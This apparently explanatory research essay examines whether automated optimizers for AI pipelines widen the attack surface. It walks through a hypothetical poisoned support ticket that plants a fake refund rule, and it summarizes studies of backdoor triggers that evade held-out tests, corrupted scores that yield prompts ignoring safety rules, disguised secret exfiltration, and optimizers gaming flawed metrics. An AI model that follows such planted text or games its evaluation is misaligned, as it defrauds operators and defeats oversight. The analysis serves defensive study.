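# Does automated optimization of AI pipelines widen the attack surface?

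## How AI pipelines are tuned automatically, and what a wider attack surface would mean

An AI pipeline is an application made of several connected parts, such as calls to a language model, a search component, software tools and stored memory. Researchers also use the term "compound AI system", which *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi et al., 2025) applies to any system that handles a task with multiple interacting components. Each part has settings, such as the wording of a prompt, the worked examples in it, the number of documents to fetch or the model to call. Developers have mostly chosen these by trial and error. An optimizer is software that automates this work by repeatedly changing a pipeline's prompts, examples, skills, code or settings and keeping the changes that score well.

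An optimizer is software that turns records of a pipeline's past use into the instructions the pipeline follows from then on. Some of those records contain text written by strangers. Whether this widens the attack surface depends on how optimizers operate and on what counts as "wider".

### A running example

An online shop's support assistant might have four parts. A query rewriter, which is a language model with its own prompt, turns the customer's message into a search query. A retriever uses that query to find passages in the shop's help pages and old support tickets. A refund tool sends money back to the customer's card and has a short text description of when the model should use it. An answering model reads the message and the retrieved passages, decides whether to call the refund tool, and writes the reply.

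Suppose a customer writes that a blender arrived cracked. The rewriter produces the query "blender", the retriever returns three user manuals, and the answering model, which hasn't been given a policy on damaged goods, declines the refund. The record of that run (the request, the reasoning, the tool calls and the result) is called a trajectory. The reply was wrong because of the query produced two steps earlier. Developers usually have a score for the final answer but none for the steps in between, so an optimizer must work out which step caused the error. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) call this the credit assignment challenge in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*.

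### One round of optimization

Most optimizers pursue the same goal, which Lee and colleagues write as

$$\max_{\Phi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu\big(\Phi(q_i),\,m_i\big)$$

Here Φ is the pipeline with its adjustable settings, each *q* is one of *N* training requests, each *m* is the information used to check the answer (a correct reply or a list of criteria), and μ is the metric that gives the answer a numerical score. The optimizer searches for the settings with the highest average score.

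Each round of tuning the support pipeline begins when the optimizer runs the pipeline on a small batch of past requests. In DSPy, an open-source framework for building and tuning pipelines, one popular optimizer uses three examples by default. A scorer then grades each trajectory. It may compare the reply with a known answer or use another language model as a judge, and it may add a written critique such as "the search query left out the damage". The scores and critiques together are the feedback. A language model then reads the rewriter's current prompt, the trajectories and the feedback, and drafts a new prompt that tells the rewriter to name the problem as well as the product.

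The optimizer runs the batch again with the new prompt. If the score rises, it tests the prompt on held-out requests, which played no part in drafting the change. If the old prompt handled 31 of 50 held-out requests correctly and the new one handles 36, the optimizer keeps the new prompt and starts another round from it. It would have discarded the draft had the count dropped to 30. Testing on held-out requests is good practice, but the software does not always enforce it. If a developer supplies no separate validation set, the same DSPy optimizer logs a warning and uses the training requests for both drafting and testing.

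*Build, Judge, Optimize* (Herrera, Sheth and colleagues, 2026), a report from the delivery company DoorDash and the firm Metis, describes the loop at production scale in a grocery assistant called MAGIC. The process starts from logged conversations with customers. Replaying them unchanged can fail because the re-tuned assistant may no longer say what the customer's second message was answering. The simulator therefore checks whether the assistant's new action means the same as the logged one. If it does, the simulator replays the real customer's next message; if not, a language model plays the customer. The optimizer accepts a new set of prompts only if the held-out score improves and the safety score does not fall.

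### The main kinds of optimizer

The simplest approach, which *DSPy* (2023) described under the name BootstrapFewShot, collects worked examples. A copy of the pipeline, the "teacher", attempts each training request. When the result passes the metric, the optimizer adds the inputs and outputs of every part to that part's prompt as examples, leaving the instructions unchanged. By default, each part receives up to four of these examples, and labelled examples from the training data bring the total up to sixteen, according to DSPy's documentation page *BootstrapFewShot family*. As Opsahl-Ong and colleagues state, the method assumes that every intermediate step is correct if the final answer scores well. A bad search query that didn't spoil the final answer can therefore be stored as an example for later queries.

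MIPROv2 tunes both instructions and examples. According to DSPy, it first collects high-scoring runs, then has a language model draft many candidate instructions from the pipeline's code, its data and those runs, and finally searches for the combination that works best across all the parts. A statistical model predicts which combinations are worth testing, so the optimizer doesn't have to test them all. The original version, MIPRO, beat the alternatives on five of seven tasks, by as much as 13% in accuracy. A typical simple optimization run costs about two dollars and takes about ten minutes, according to DSPy.

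TextGrad is modelled on the training of neural networks, where a numerical error passes backwards through the layers, but it uses written criticism in place of the number. Lee and colleagues describe three stages. One model compares the final answer with a reference and writes down what is wrong, another turns that critique into suggestions for each part of the pipeline, and a third rewrites each part's prompt accordingly. In the support example, a complaint about the declined refund would pass back from the answering model to the rewriter, and both prompts might change. A related system, Trace, rewrites all the prompts in a single model call instead of passing criticism back from part to part.

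GEPA tunes a pipeline's prompts by evolutionary search. It picks a candidate from a pool of pipelines, has a language model revise it after reflecting on its trajectories and feedback, and adds the revised version to the pool if it does better than its parent. It favours parents that are best on at least one task, so that an unusual but useful idea survives even when its average score is mediocre. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, report an average gain of 12 points over six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, against about 6 for both MIPROv2 and TextGrad. In one of their examples, the prompt for a query-writing step grew from one sentence to a page of advice. The tuned prompt included, as an illustration, a query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. This looks very much like a leftover from a training question, which suggests that details of the training data can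 end up in the instructions.

*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) tunes pipelines with different kinds of components by training a small scoring model for each one to predict how much its output will help the final result. The optimizer can then improve a prompt, a model's weights, the choice of model or a numerical setting, each with a suitable method, and it keeps a change only if the whole pipeline's score rises on a validation set. Across five pipelines, the average improvement over the best competing method was 11.92%. One of the five resembles the running example, with a question rewriter, a retriever and an answer generator. For the retriever, the optimizer chooses only whether to fetch 1, 5, 10 or 25 passages and does not change the search method. Wu and colleagues also found that one tuned prompt had acquired a strict limit on answer length, which they trace to a metric that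 favours short answers.

More recent optimizers go beyond the prompts of a fixed program, and some edit skills. A skill is a stored file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent (a language model working in steps with tools) loads to do a kind of task. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to read scored trajectories and propose a limited number of additions, deletions and replacements to one skill file. An edit is kept only if it raises the held-out score, and rejected edits go back to the model as a record of what failed. The final files contain 300 to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) after one to four accepted edits. Among other skill optimizers, EvoSkill also requires a gain in held-out success, while Trace2Skill distils skills from trajectories, according to the overview in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*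 (2026).

The harness is the code around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and permissions, and optimizers now rewrite it too. *ActiveSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on an optimizer that diagnoses failed runs and then patches prompts, tool interfaces and control logic. It adds a method for choosing which failures to work on next. This raised success on two agent benchmarks by 4.4 and 7.5 points over the same optimizer with a fixed order of tasks.

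Joint optimization means tuning two or more parts of a pipeline together against one score for the whole. Most of these methods can do this, but in different ways.

| Optimizer | What it changes | Several parts against one score? | Only text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BootstrapFewShot | Worked examples | Yes, from runs that pass the final metric | Yes |
| MIPROv2 | Instructions and worked examples | Yes, searching over combinations | Yes |
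| TextGrad | Prompts | Yes, through critiques passed backwards | Yes |
| GEPA | Prompts | Yes, one part per round by default, or all at once | Yes |
| Optimas | Prompts, model weights, model choice, numerical settings | Yes, one part at a time with a check on the whole | No |
| SkillOpt | One skill file | No, the rest of the agent stays fixed | Yes |
| ActiveSaddler | Prompts, tool interfaces, control logic | Yes | No |

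An optimizer that changes only text can still change what a pipeline does with money, because the shop's refund rules are text in a prompt. It can also rewrite more than a developer expects. LangWatch, which sells software for such applications, warns in its documentation that MIPROv2 and GEPA also rewrite tool descriptions in one common type of DSPy agent, because the agent's instructions contain them.

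### Who uses them

Until recently, few teams tuned their AI pipelines automatically. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed developers of deployed agents between July and October 2025. Of the 53 who answered the question on prompts, 79% wrote them by hand or with some help from a model, and 9% used an optimizer. Only one of the 20 teams they interviewed had explored optimizers. These figures are rough because the sample leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks.

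Dropbox engineers used to improve the company's chat assistant by reading failures, editing the prompt and testing the result. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) reports that they replaced this routine with GEPA, an optimizer that replays past internal chats and learns from the verdicts of model judges. The new process produced six candidate prompts in two weeks, compared with five changes by engineers in the month before, and the launched prompt cut incomplete answers by 26%. Dropbox keeps most edits small and targeted, and automatically checks each candidate's structure, completeness, caching behaviour and size. None of the listed checks looks for instructions that an outsider might have planted.

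The judges in these systems are often tuned too. DoorDash used GEPA to raise its judge's agreement with human reviewers from 84.1% to 91.4% before using that judge to steer the assistant. Dropbox applied DSPy to a model that judges the relevance of search results, and Wang and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, note that such judges are used for ranking, generating training data and offline evaluation. In *optimizing gepa for production*, Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, describes tuning a model that reviews conversations. The GEPA project counts more than 50 production uses, and GEPA's *use cases* include the search for relevant tables in a data assistant from the software company Databricks. All of these accounts come from companies describing their own successes or from a project promoting its tool. They show that automatic tuning has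 reached products with real users, but not how common it has become since the 2025 survey.

### Security terms

An attack surface is the set of points through which an attacker can influence a system. For the support assistant, it includes the box where customers type, the help pages, the old tickets, the refund tool's software and the engineers' accounts.

Poisoning means corrupting the data or feedback that a system learns from. An attacker might file misleading support tickets, hoping the optimizer will include them in a training batch, or tamper with the ratings used as scores. Prompt injection is text in a system's input that the model follows as if it were an operator's instruction. For example, a stored ticket might tell the assistant to approve refunds, and the answering model might comply when the retriever fetches that ticket. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when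 a chosen trigger is present. For example, an assistant might pass every test but pay out whenever a message contains a particular odd phrase. Held-out requests will not reveal the backdoor unless one of them includes that phrase.

Poisoning, backdoors and injection overlap in practice. Poisoning describes how an attacker gets in during learning, and a backdoor is one thing the attacker may leave behind. Injection usually happens while a system is in use, but an optimizer's drafting model also reads trajectories, so a single planted sentence could both inject instructions into that model and poison the pipeline it is tuning. Researchers usually measure the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Studies define success differently, so their rates are hard to compare.

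### Four claims and a baseline

The statement that automated optimization widens the attack surface combines at least four claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

1. Tuning adds entry points, so that an attacker can influence the pipeline through channels that would otherwise not exist.
2. Tuning spreads corruption more widely from one part to others.
3. Tuning makes corruption last longer.
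4. Tuning leaves the finished pipeline less resistant to attack, even if nobody interfered with the tuning itself.

The formula for the optimizer's goal includes the training requests, the reference answers and the metric, and each might be a new entry point. Agrawal and colleagues illustrated how strongly the metric steers the search by deliberately reversing the reward. GEPA then evolved an instruction that cut GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics contest from 76% to 10% while still describing the task correctly. The experiment involved no intruder, so it doesn't show whether a real attacker could reach the metric or how much control they would gain by partially corrupting it.

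Errors can spread between the parts of any pipeline, since a bad query spoils the answer whether a person or an optimizer wrote the prompts. Tuning may add to this by copying material from one part's output into another part's permanent instructions, or by teaching the parts to rely on each other more. Herrera and colleagues saw a harmless example of the second effect when joint tuning taught MAGIC's coordinating agent to pass customers' stored preferences to the other agents. The agent would pass on a false preference in the same way.

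Deleting a malicious ticket ends an attack that works by injection alone, but it comes too late if an optimizer has already turned the ticket's content into a rule or a worked example. Tuned text can also keep working in a different system. Yang and colleagues moved a spreadsheet skill from one coding agent, Codex, to another, Claude Code, where it raised the score by 59.7 points, and GEPA prompts tuned on a small open model still helped GPT-4.1 Mini. These examples are benign, but they suggest that swapping the model or the harness would not reliably remove the effects of tuned text.

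It is least obvious whether tuning lowers resistance to attack. An optimizer can remove a cautious instruction that lowers the score, unless the metric rewards caution. But a tuned prompt may also state more clearly what the assistant must not do. When Herrera and colleagues compared joint tuning with tuning each agent separately, the pass rate on safety and compliance rose from 76% to 88%. That measure covered food safety, content moderation and platform policy, but not attacks on the system. An optimizer also produced both versions, so the result doesn't show how either would compare with a handwritten prompt.

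The baseline throughout is a hand-tuned pipeline with the same rewriter, retriever, refund tool and answering model, in which an engineer reads failed conversations and edits the prompts. This pipeline is already open to injection through its retrieved passages, and the engineer can paste a misleading ticket into a prompt as easily as an optimizer can. An attack that works equally well on both versions is a weakness of AI pipelines in general and isn't evidence about whether optimization widens the attack surface. Compared with an optimizer, the engineer reads fewer logs, makes fewer changes and may notice a sentence that doesn't belong, and these differences could make the hand-tuned pipeline more or less vulnerable.

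Studies often use a pipeline that nobody has tuned as the baseline instead, which can be misleading. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% on one spreadsheet benchmark with no skill file, 72.9% with a file written by a person, and 80.7% with SkillOpt's. The hand-written file alone achieved four-fifths of SkillOpt's gain over no file. Hand-tuning could likewise account for much of a change in vulnerability, and researchers couldn't tell without testing a hand-tuned version.

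## Threat analysis: how corruption could spread, and what could stop it

Anyone can file a support ticket with the shop, though outsiders can't edit its support assistant's prompts. The shop stores tickets, the retriever searches them, and the optimizer takes its training requests from them. The attack route below is a thought experiment that assumes every step succeeds.

### One ticket's route through the assistant

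The attacker submits a ticket complaining about a damaged kettle. It mentions in passing a goodwill programme that doesn't exist, under which staff supposedly refund orders without asking for a photo. The assistant declines the refund, and the attacker rates the conversation badly.

The optimizer later picks this conversation for a training batch. The trajectory contains the full text of the ticket, the search query, the retrieved passages and the refusal. A judge model reads all this and criticizes the query for leaving out the damage and the goodwill programme. It is right about the damage but wrong about the programme. The drafting model then writes a new prompt instructing the rewriter to name any damage and add the programme's name to the query. Because naming the damage helps, the new prompt scores 36 out of 50 on held-out requests, up from 31, and the optimizer keeps both instructions.

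The retriever's results change even though nobody has modified it. Queries about damage now contain a phrase that appears in only one stored document, the attacker's ticket, so that ticket ranks near the top for every customer with a broken product. The answering model reads in the ticket that staff pay such claims without a photo, and it calls the refund tool. Deleting the ticket would stop these refunds, but the rewriter would keep adding the phrase, and any later ticket that contained it would also rank near the top.

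A hand-tuned assistant shares some of this risk. Its retriever could also find the ticket when a complaint happened to resemble it, and its answering model could also base its answer on it. Automated tuning also links the ticket to every other damage complaint, a link an engineer would probably have questioned.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, recommend tracing a single influence in this way instead of examining each part separately. At each step they ask whether the text has gained authority. The shop had good reason to store the ticket as a record of what a customer claimed, but that didn't make it a valid search instruction, let alone grounds for a payment. They consider a higher score evidence that a change is useful, but not enough by itself to justify applying the change more widely. The original text needn't be malicious.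 An optimizer could turn an employee's honest one-time exception for a regular customer into a rule for everyone.

### Which part is to blame?

The improper refund raises the credit assignment problem again. A change to the rewriter, the retriever, the answering model or the refund tool could have prevented the payment, so the optimizer can't identify the cause from a single score for the final answer. It might add a photo requirement to the answering model's prompt, which would stop this fraud but leave the planted phrase in the rewriter. The same problem helped the attacker earlier, when the planted instruction received part of the credit for an improvement that came entirely from the instruction next to it.

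Optimas, the optimizer that trains a small scoring model for each part, is designed to solve this problem. To train a scorer for the rewriter, it would run the assistant up to that point, sample two candidate queries, run the remaining parts several times with each, and label as better the query with the higher average final score. Wu and colleagues found that their scorers ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% on medical questions to 91% on a coding task. A GPT-4o judge given 20 examples to learn from was right 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. This suggests that optimizers that rely on a model's written criticism may be poor at assigning blame.

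Scorers like these should make unintentional mistakes easier to locate. They offer less protection against poisoning because Optimas derives all of them from the final score. If false ratings reward refunds without photos, the rewriter's scorer will learn to give higher scores to queries that lead to such refunds, just as another scorer learned the metric's bias toward short answers. The scorers also share one underlying language model, so bad training data for one part could in principle distort the scores for the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that the decentralized design may create more opportunities to detect misuse, but they did not test this with attacks.

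A local check would be more useful against poisoning if it didn't depend on the final score. For example, the shop could require that a query mention only things the customer wrote about. This rule would catch the planted phrase the next time someone reported a broken kettle. However, checks on single parts can still miss attacks that combine weaknesses in several parts.

### The chance of meeting a poisoned example

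Suppose that a share *p* of the training examples is poisoned, each batch holds *b* examples, and the optimizer runs for *T* rounds. If it draws the examples at random, the chance that it meets at least one poisoned example is

$$1-(1-p)^{bT}$$

If 1% of examples are poisoned, an optimizer that runs 50 rounds with batches of three makes 150 draws and has a 78% chance of drawing at least one poisoned example. An engineer who reads 25 conversations from the same logs has a 22% chance of seeing one. Automation raises the exposure here simply because the software reads more examples.

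The risk also depends on how the optimizer chooses examples. The shop's assistant originally failed on 19 of 50 requests, or 38%. If an optimizer reads only failures, and the attacker makes sure the poisoned requests always fail, the poisoned share of what it reads rises from 1% to about 2.6%, and its chance of reading at least one poisoned request rises to 98%. The engineer's chance rises to 48% if he or she also reads only failures. An optimizer that works through its whole training set will read every poisoned example in it.

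Chen and colleagues describe PoisonedEvolution, an attack on agents' skills that succeeds only if the attacker's records enter the stream of experience, receive credit for a good result, and have their content survive when a model writes the final instructions. The formula covers only the first of these conditions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one encounter in 20 led to a lasting change. The chance of at least one lasting change over the 150 draws would then be about 7%, compared with a 78% chance of at least one encounter. Only experiments can supply the real rate.

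### Whether testing removes bad changes

There are good reasons to expect an optimizer to discard most corruption. It averages scores over many requests, so one false rating barely changes the average. The drafting model turns what it reads into general advice, which tends to leave out odd details. Experiments with simple injections have partly confirmed this. Held-out testing then rejects changes that make the pipeline worse. For example, a planted rule to refund every order would fail, since most customers in the test aren't owed a refund. An engineer editing prompts by hand may have no such test, so by this argument the tuned pipeline could be safer.

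The argument holds only if the damage shows up in the test, and a backdoor is designed so that it doesn't. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) trains a small model to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in some training examples, a short phrase comes before the question and the target answer agrees with the user. The resulting model accepts nearly every wrong suggestion when the phrase is present, while its accuracy without the phrase stays at about 88%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small add-on sets of model weights. Attack success passed 90% once 23 poisoned examples made up 4.2% of the training data, while accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed.

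Suppose a tuned version of the shop's assistant contains a backdoor whose trigger occurs in 0.5% of traffic. The chance that 200 random validation requests all miss the trigger is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%. With the 50 held-out requests of the running example, the chance is 78%. The shop would need about 600 requests to be 95% sure of including the trigger at least once.

Triggering the backdoor once during testing may not lead the optimizer to reject the prompt. Over 200 requests, a prompt that raises accuracy from 62% to 72% gains 20 correct answers even after losing one to the backdoor, so the optimizer would keep it. A trigger rate of 0.5% is also an optimistic assumption for the defender. If the attacker chooses a phrase that ordinary customers never use, no number of random customer requests will reveal the backdoor.

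Held-out requests can even help the attacker if they come from the same logs as the training requests. If 1% of the logs are poisoned, a validation set of 50 requests has a 39% chance of containing at least one poisoned request, and a false label on that request would reward the planted behaviour.

A tuned prompt is easier to inspect than a tuned model because people can read it. A reviewer could check one of SkillOpt's short skill files in a few minutes for a condition that doesn't belong. Results from backdoored model weights therefore probably overstate how hard it would be to find a backdoor in a prompt. These results apply more directly to optimizers such as Optimas, which can also train the weights.

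### Does more clean data help?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed amount of poison matters less as a language model's clean training data grows. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish, through the training text.

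With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger produced gibberish in models of every size, although the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on a backdoor that made a Llama model comply with harmful requests. Within each of these experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data.

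The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies a lot with the task, though. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 for a backdoor that makes fine-tuned models more compliant. *SilentCall* (2026), which planted hidden tool calls in an agent's model, reports that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Attacks commonly succeeded with about 1,000 or more. Clean examples helped the attacker in that study because they taught the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent pattern across models. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters but only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B.

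Poison may also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) covers that stage for a model with 4 billion parameters. When poison made up 0.1% of the original training data, the trigger still worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts after all the later training. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it did so on at most 1.4% of prompts. The lowest rate is roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. Each result comes from a single training run, and the planted behaviour was more complex than producing gibberish, so it's hard to tell whether the later training or the harder task explains the low success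 rates.

None of these studies involved an optimizer that edits prompts, and I would expect the figure of 250 to carry over badly.

Model training passes over every document, while an optimizer that makes 150 draws uses only a sample. With ten poisoned tickets among 1,000, the optimizer has a 78% chance of drawing at least one. With ten among 100,000, the chance is only 1.5%. For this kind of optimizer, the share of poisoned tickets matters, so adding clean data offers protection. An agent that learns from every conversation would lose that protection.

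Once read, however, a poisoned ticket can take effect in fewer steps than poisoned training data. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must go through a certain number of successive small updates on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor, whereas a drafting model can turn one ticket into a standing instruction in a single edit. An attacker might therefore need far fewer than 250 tickets, provided the optimizer reads the right one.

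### Whether compromise compounds

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that corruption grows with each round of learning. They survey agents that change their own prompts, memory, tools or weights without human approval of each change. Text planted in such an agent persists and affects what it does next, and therefore the experience it later learns from. They say that later versions inherit the corruption "without dilution", and that safety precautions often reduce performance, so an optimizer may drop them. They divide the attack surface into 25 categories and judge that 17 are critical and have no effective defence.

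Their best-known figure is that a 1% loss of safety per generation compounds to a 40% loss after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right, since 0.99 to the power of 50 is about 0.6, but the 1% is assumed rather than measured. The calculation also requires that safety fall in every generation and that nobody repair the losses. An optimizer that rewrites its prompt each round could delete a planted sentence as easily as preserve it. DoorDash's rule for its grocery assistant, which rejects any new set of prompts that lowers the safety score, is meant to prevent this kind of decline.

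However, such a rule can miss small losses. If an assistant passes about 95% of safety tests, its score on a new random sample of 200 tests will typically vary by about 1.5 percentage points by chance, which is enough to hide a 1% decline. Comparing each version with the original as well as the previous one would help, because after ten such declines the pass rate would have fallen from 95% to about 86%, a drop that 200 tests would usually reveal. Lin and colleagues also recommend tracking safety across generations.

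The researchers also tested two open-source assistants powered by GPT-5, trying 40 attacks three times each. Hermes writes executable skills from its own conversations, and by default its security scanner doesn't check them. OpenClaw holds proposed additions until the user approves them. Hermes's self-learning route stored all 40 attacks as skills, while OpenClaw held all 40 in its approval queue. When the researchers sent the attacks through Hermes's ordinary installation route, where the scanner does run, it blocked only one. In one case, the model that writes the skills turned an openly malicious request into a harmless-looking helper function that still sent a secret to an outside address.

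This is good evidence that planted content can persist when a system turns experience into stored skills without any check. It provides little evidence about whether attacks compound, because the researchers measured whether the attacks reached storage, not whether they grew over later generations. They also didn't test whether users would have refused the 40 proposals in OpenClaw's queue. Hermes lacks the held-out test that SkillOpt applies to every edit, so its results may not carry over to optimizers that have one. The size of the difference between Hermes and OpenClaw is also uncertain, because Lin and colleagues say in one place that Hermes exposes 3.5 times as many categories of attack surface, and in another that it exposes twice as many.

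Chen and colleagues caution that evidence of persistence isn't evidence of spread, and that success rates from different studies aren't comparable when each study counts different opportunities for attack. Most of the work they reviewed deals with how bad content enters, when it becomes active and how to block it locally. Much less deals with repair, which is harder to demonstrate because an attack can succeed through any path the repair misses. The shop would have to remove the ticket, the instruction in the rewriter's prompt, any worked examples that came from the affected runs, and any later prompts that the optimizer built on them. It would then have to run the optimizer again and check that the phrase didn't come back.

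## Experiments that poison the requests, scores or shared updates an optimizer uses

The attacker in the shop example could file tickets and rate conversations but couldn't edit a prompt. Researchers have tested attacks through requests, scores, and the updates that several organizations exchange when they tune one prompt together. The damage depended heavily on which of these the attacker used. In the main study, harmful requests alone had no ill effect, while corrupted scores raised the attack success rate from 7% to as much as 54%.

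### Harmful requests alone

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), from Tsinghua University and Microsoft, ran what they describe as the first systematic study of poisoning in prompt optimization. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* was released in October 2025 and published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The researchers assumed an attacker who can't touch the model's weights or the optimizer's code but can send requests and, in some runs, influence the scores. They point out that a company tuning on customer data may not be able to look at individual requests for privacy reasons, so its staff might see only the overall results.

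The researchers attacked a very small pipeline, in which GPT-4.1 answered requests under one system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). The initial prompt only instructed it to be a helpful assistant. TextGrad, an optimizer that turns written criticism into prompt edits, used the same model to revise that prompt. The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. The researchers used 100 for training and 300 for testing. TextGrad ran for 50 steps with 10 requests per step, so it used each training request about five times. A reward model, which is trained to grade replies, supplied a helpfulness score.

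The ASR in this study is the share of the 300 test requests that produced a harmful reply, according to a classifier and some fixed rules. The researchers measured it after every step and reported the change as

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}=\max(\mathrm{ASR}_1,\ldots,\mathrm{ASR}_N)-\mathrm{ASR}_0$$

where ASR₀ is the rate before tuning and *N* is the number of steps. They took the maximum because a developer might stop tuning at any step, and the worst prompt might then be the one in use.

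This choice biases the result upward. If tuning had no effect and the true rate stayed at 7%, a measurement on 300 requests would typically be off by about 1.5 points, and the highest of 50 independent measurements would be about 10%. ΔASR would then be +0.03 by chance. The real bias from chance is probably smaller, since every step used the same test requests and neighbouring prompts resemble each other. A bigger problem is that developers don't usually pick the most harmful prompt of a run. They would deploy the last one or the one with the best score, and either could be much safer than the most harmful one.

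With harmful requests and an untampered helpfulness score, ΔASR was −0.02. The worst of the 50 tuned prompts had an ASR of 5%, compared with 7% at the start. Because the measure uses the worst prompt, it tends to overstate harm, so this is strong evidence that the requests did no damage in that run. After the first batch, the optimizer rewrote the prompt to prioritize safety and refuse harmful requests, although its instructions mentioned only helpfulness. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) reports that requests can do more harm when an agent turns its tasks into stored skills, but those tasks contain planted instructions, not just harmful questions.

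### Why the choice of score matters

The researchers suspected that the helpfulness score had protected the assistant because it already included a judgement about harm, so they repeated the run with the same harmful requests and a different score. The reward model also grades correctness, and tuning for correctness produced a ΔASR of +0.18. A second reward model, which separates helpfulness from harmlessness more strictly, produced +0.16. Nobody had tampered with these scores, and a developer might make the same change of score without thinking about security.

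Refusing to answer a dangerous question can score well if the grader measures harm, but it rarely does if the grader measures correctness. When refusals score badly, an optimizer will look for wording that produces fewer of them. This could happen at the shop if customers' ratings are the score, because turning down a fraudulent refund request would count as a failure for the optimizer to fix. If the score measures whether the assistant followed the refund policy, the same refusal is rewarded. An engineer tuning by hand also has goals that appear in no metric, such as not giving money to fraudsters, and would probably pursue them whatever the score measured.

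All of these runs trained only on harmful requests, so they can't show whether a correctness score would also weaken an assistant tuned on ordinary traffic.

| Training requests | Score the optimizer received | ASR at start | Highest ASR | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Harmful | Helpfulness, second reward model | 0.08 | 0.24 | +0.16 |
| Harmful | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.18 |
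| Harmful | Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.54 | +0.48 |
| Harmful, with fake scores in the text | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.30 | +0.23 |
| Harmful, with fake scores in the text | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.56 | +0.48 |
| 10% harmful, with fake scores in the text | Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| Harmful, with fake scores and marked boundaries | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.15 | +0.07 |

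(All rows show TextGrad with GPT-4.1. Some changes differ from the other two columns by 0.01 because of rounding.)

### Corrupted scores

Replacing the score had the largest effect. The researchers still instructed the optimizer to improve helpfulness, but the score it received measured how harmful the replies were. ΔASR rose to +0.48, and the worst prompt included an instruction to ignore the model's internal safety rules. Trace, the optimizer that rewrites everything in a single model call, gave a similar +0.45, so the weakness isn't unique to TextGrad.

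These figures are peaks, and the typical prompt seems to have been much less harmful. The harm score averaged 0.18 over the TextGrad run, where the highest ASR was 0.54. Over the Trace run it averaged 0.08, the same as at the start, and the highest ASR was 0.53. A developer who stopped the Trace run at a random step would probably have ended up with an assistant about as safe as before.

This attack would also require a lot of access. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who takes over an outside scoring service or the people who label the data. A customer of the shop can corrupt only the ratings of their own conversations. The experiment replaced every score, so it did not measure how much damage an attacker could do by controlling 1% or 10% of them.

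Errors in scores can do damage even without an attacker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt optimizers in production, mostly on contracts and compliance documents. At one point the software that loaded the reference labels flipped some of the human reviewers' decisions. The optimizer then deleted correct compliance rules from the prompt because, without them, the system's output matched a wrong label.

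In an earlier prototype, an optimizer tuning a model that rated code from 1 to 5 replaced the entire grading guide with a placeholder. The model stopped producing ratings, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 for everything. Those 3s were slightly closer to the reference scores than the model's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimizer kept the broken prompt.

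These cases suggest that averaging may not dilute a few bad scores, because an optimizer compares many prompts and keeps whichever benefits most from the error. Wahi argues that the search selects for errors in the evaluation instead of cancelling them out. The evidence is anecdotal, coming from single runs on test sets of 9 to 100 cases, and the small sets may partly explain why the flipped label had so much influence. *GEPA* points the same way, since reversing its reward wrecked a mathematics prompt. So does *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026), in which ordinary prompt optimizers aimed at a danger score made several families of models produce more dangerous replies.

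*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) studies a related attack on systems in which a model grades its own answers and then trains on the grades. Attackers who control only the training prompts choose ones that the model grades unreliably. The updated model then produces the next round of grades, so early errors can grow. This attack changes the model's weights, but the shop would face a similar risk if it let the assistant's own model judge the replies, because an attacker who can only send requests would also gain some influence over the scores.

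### Fake scores written into requests

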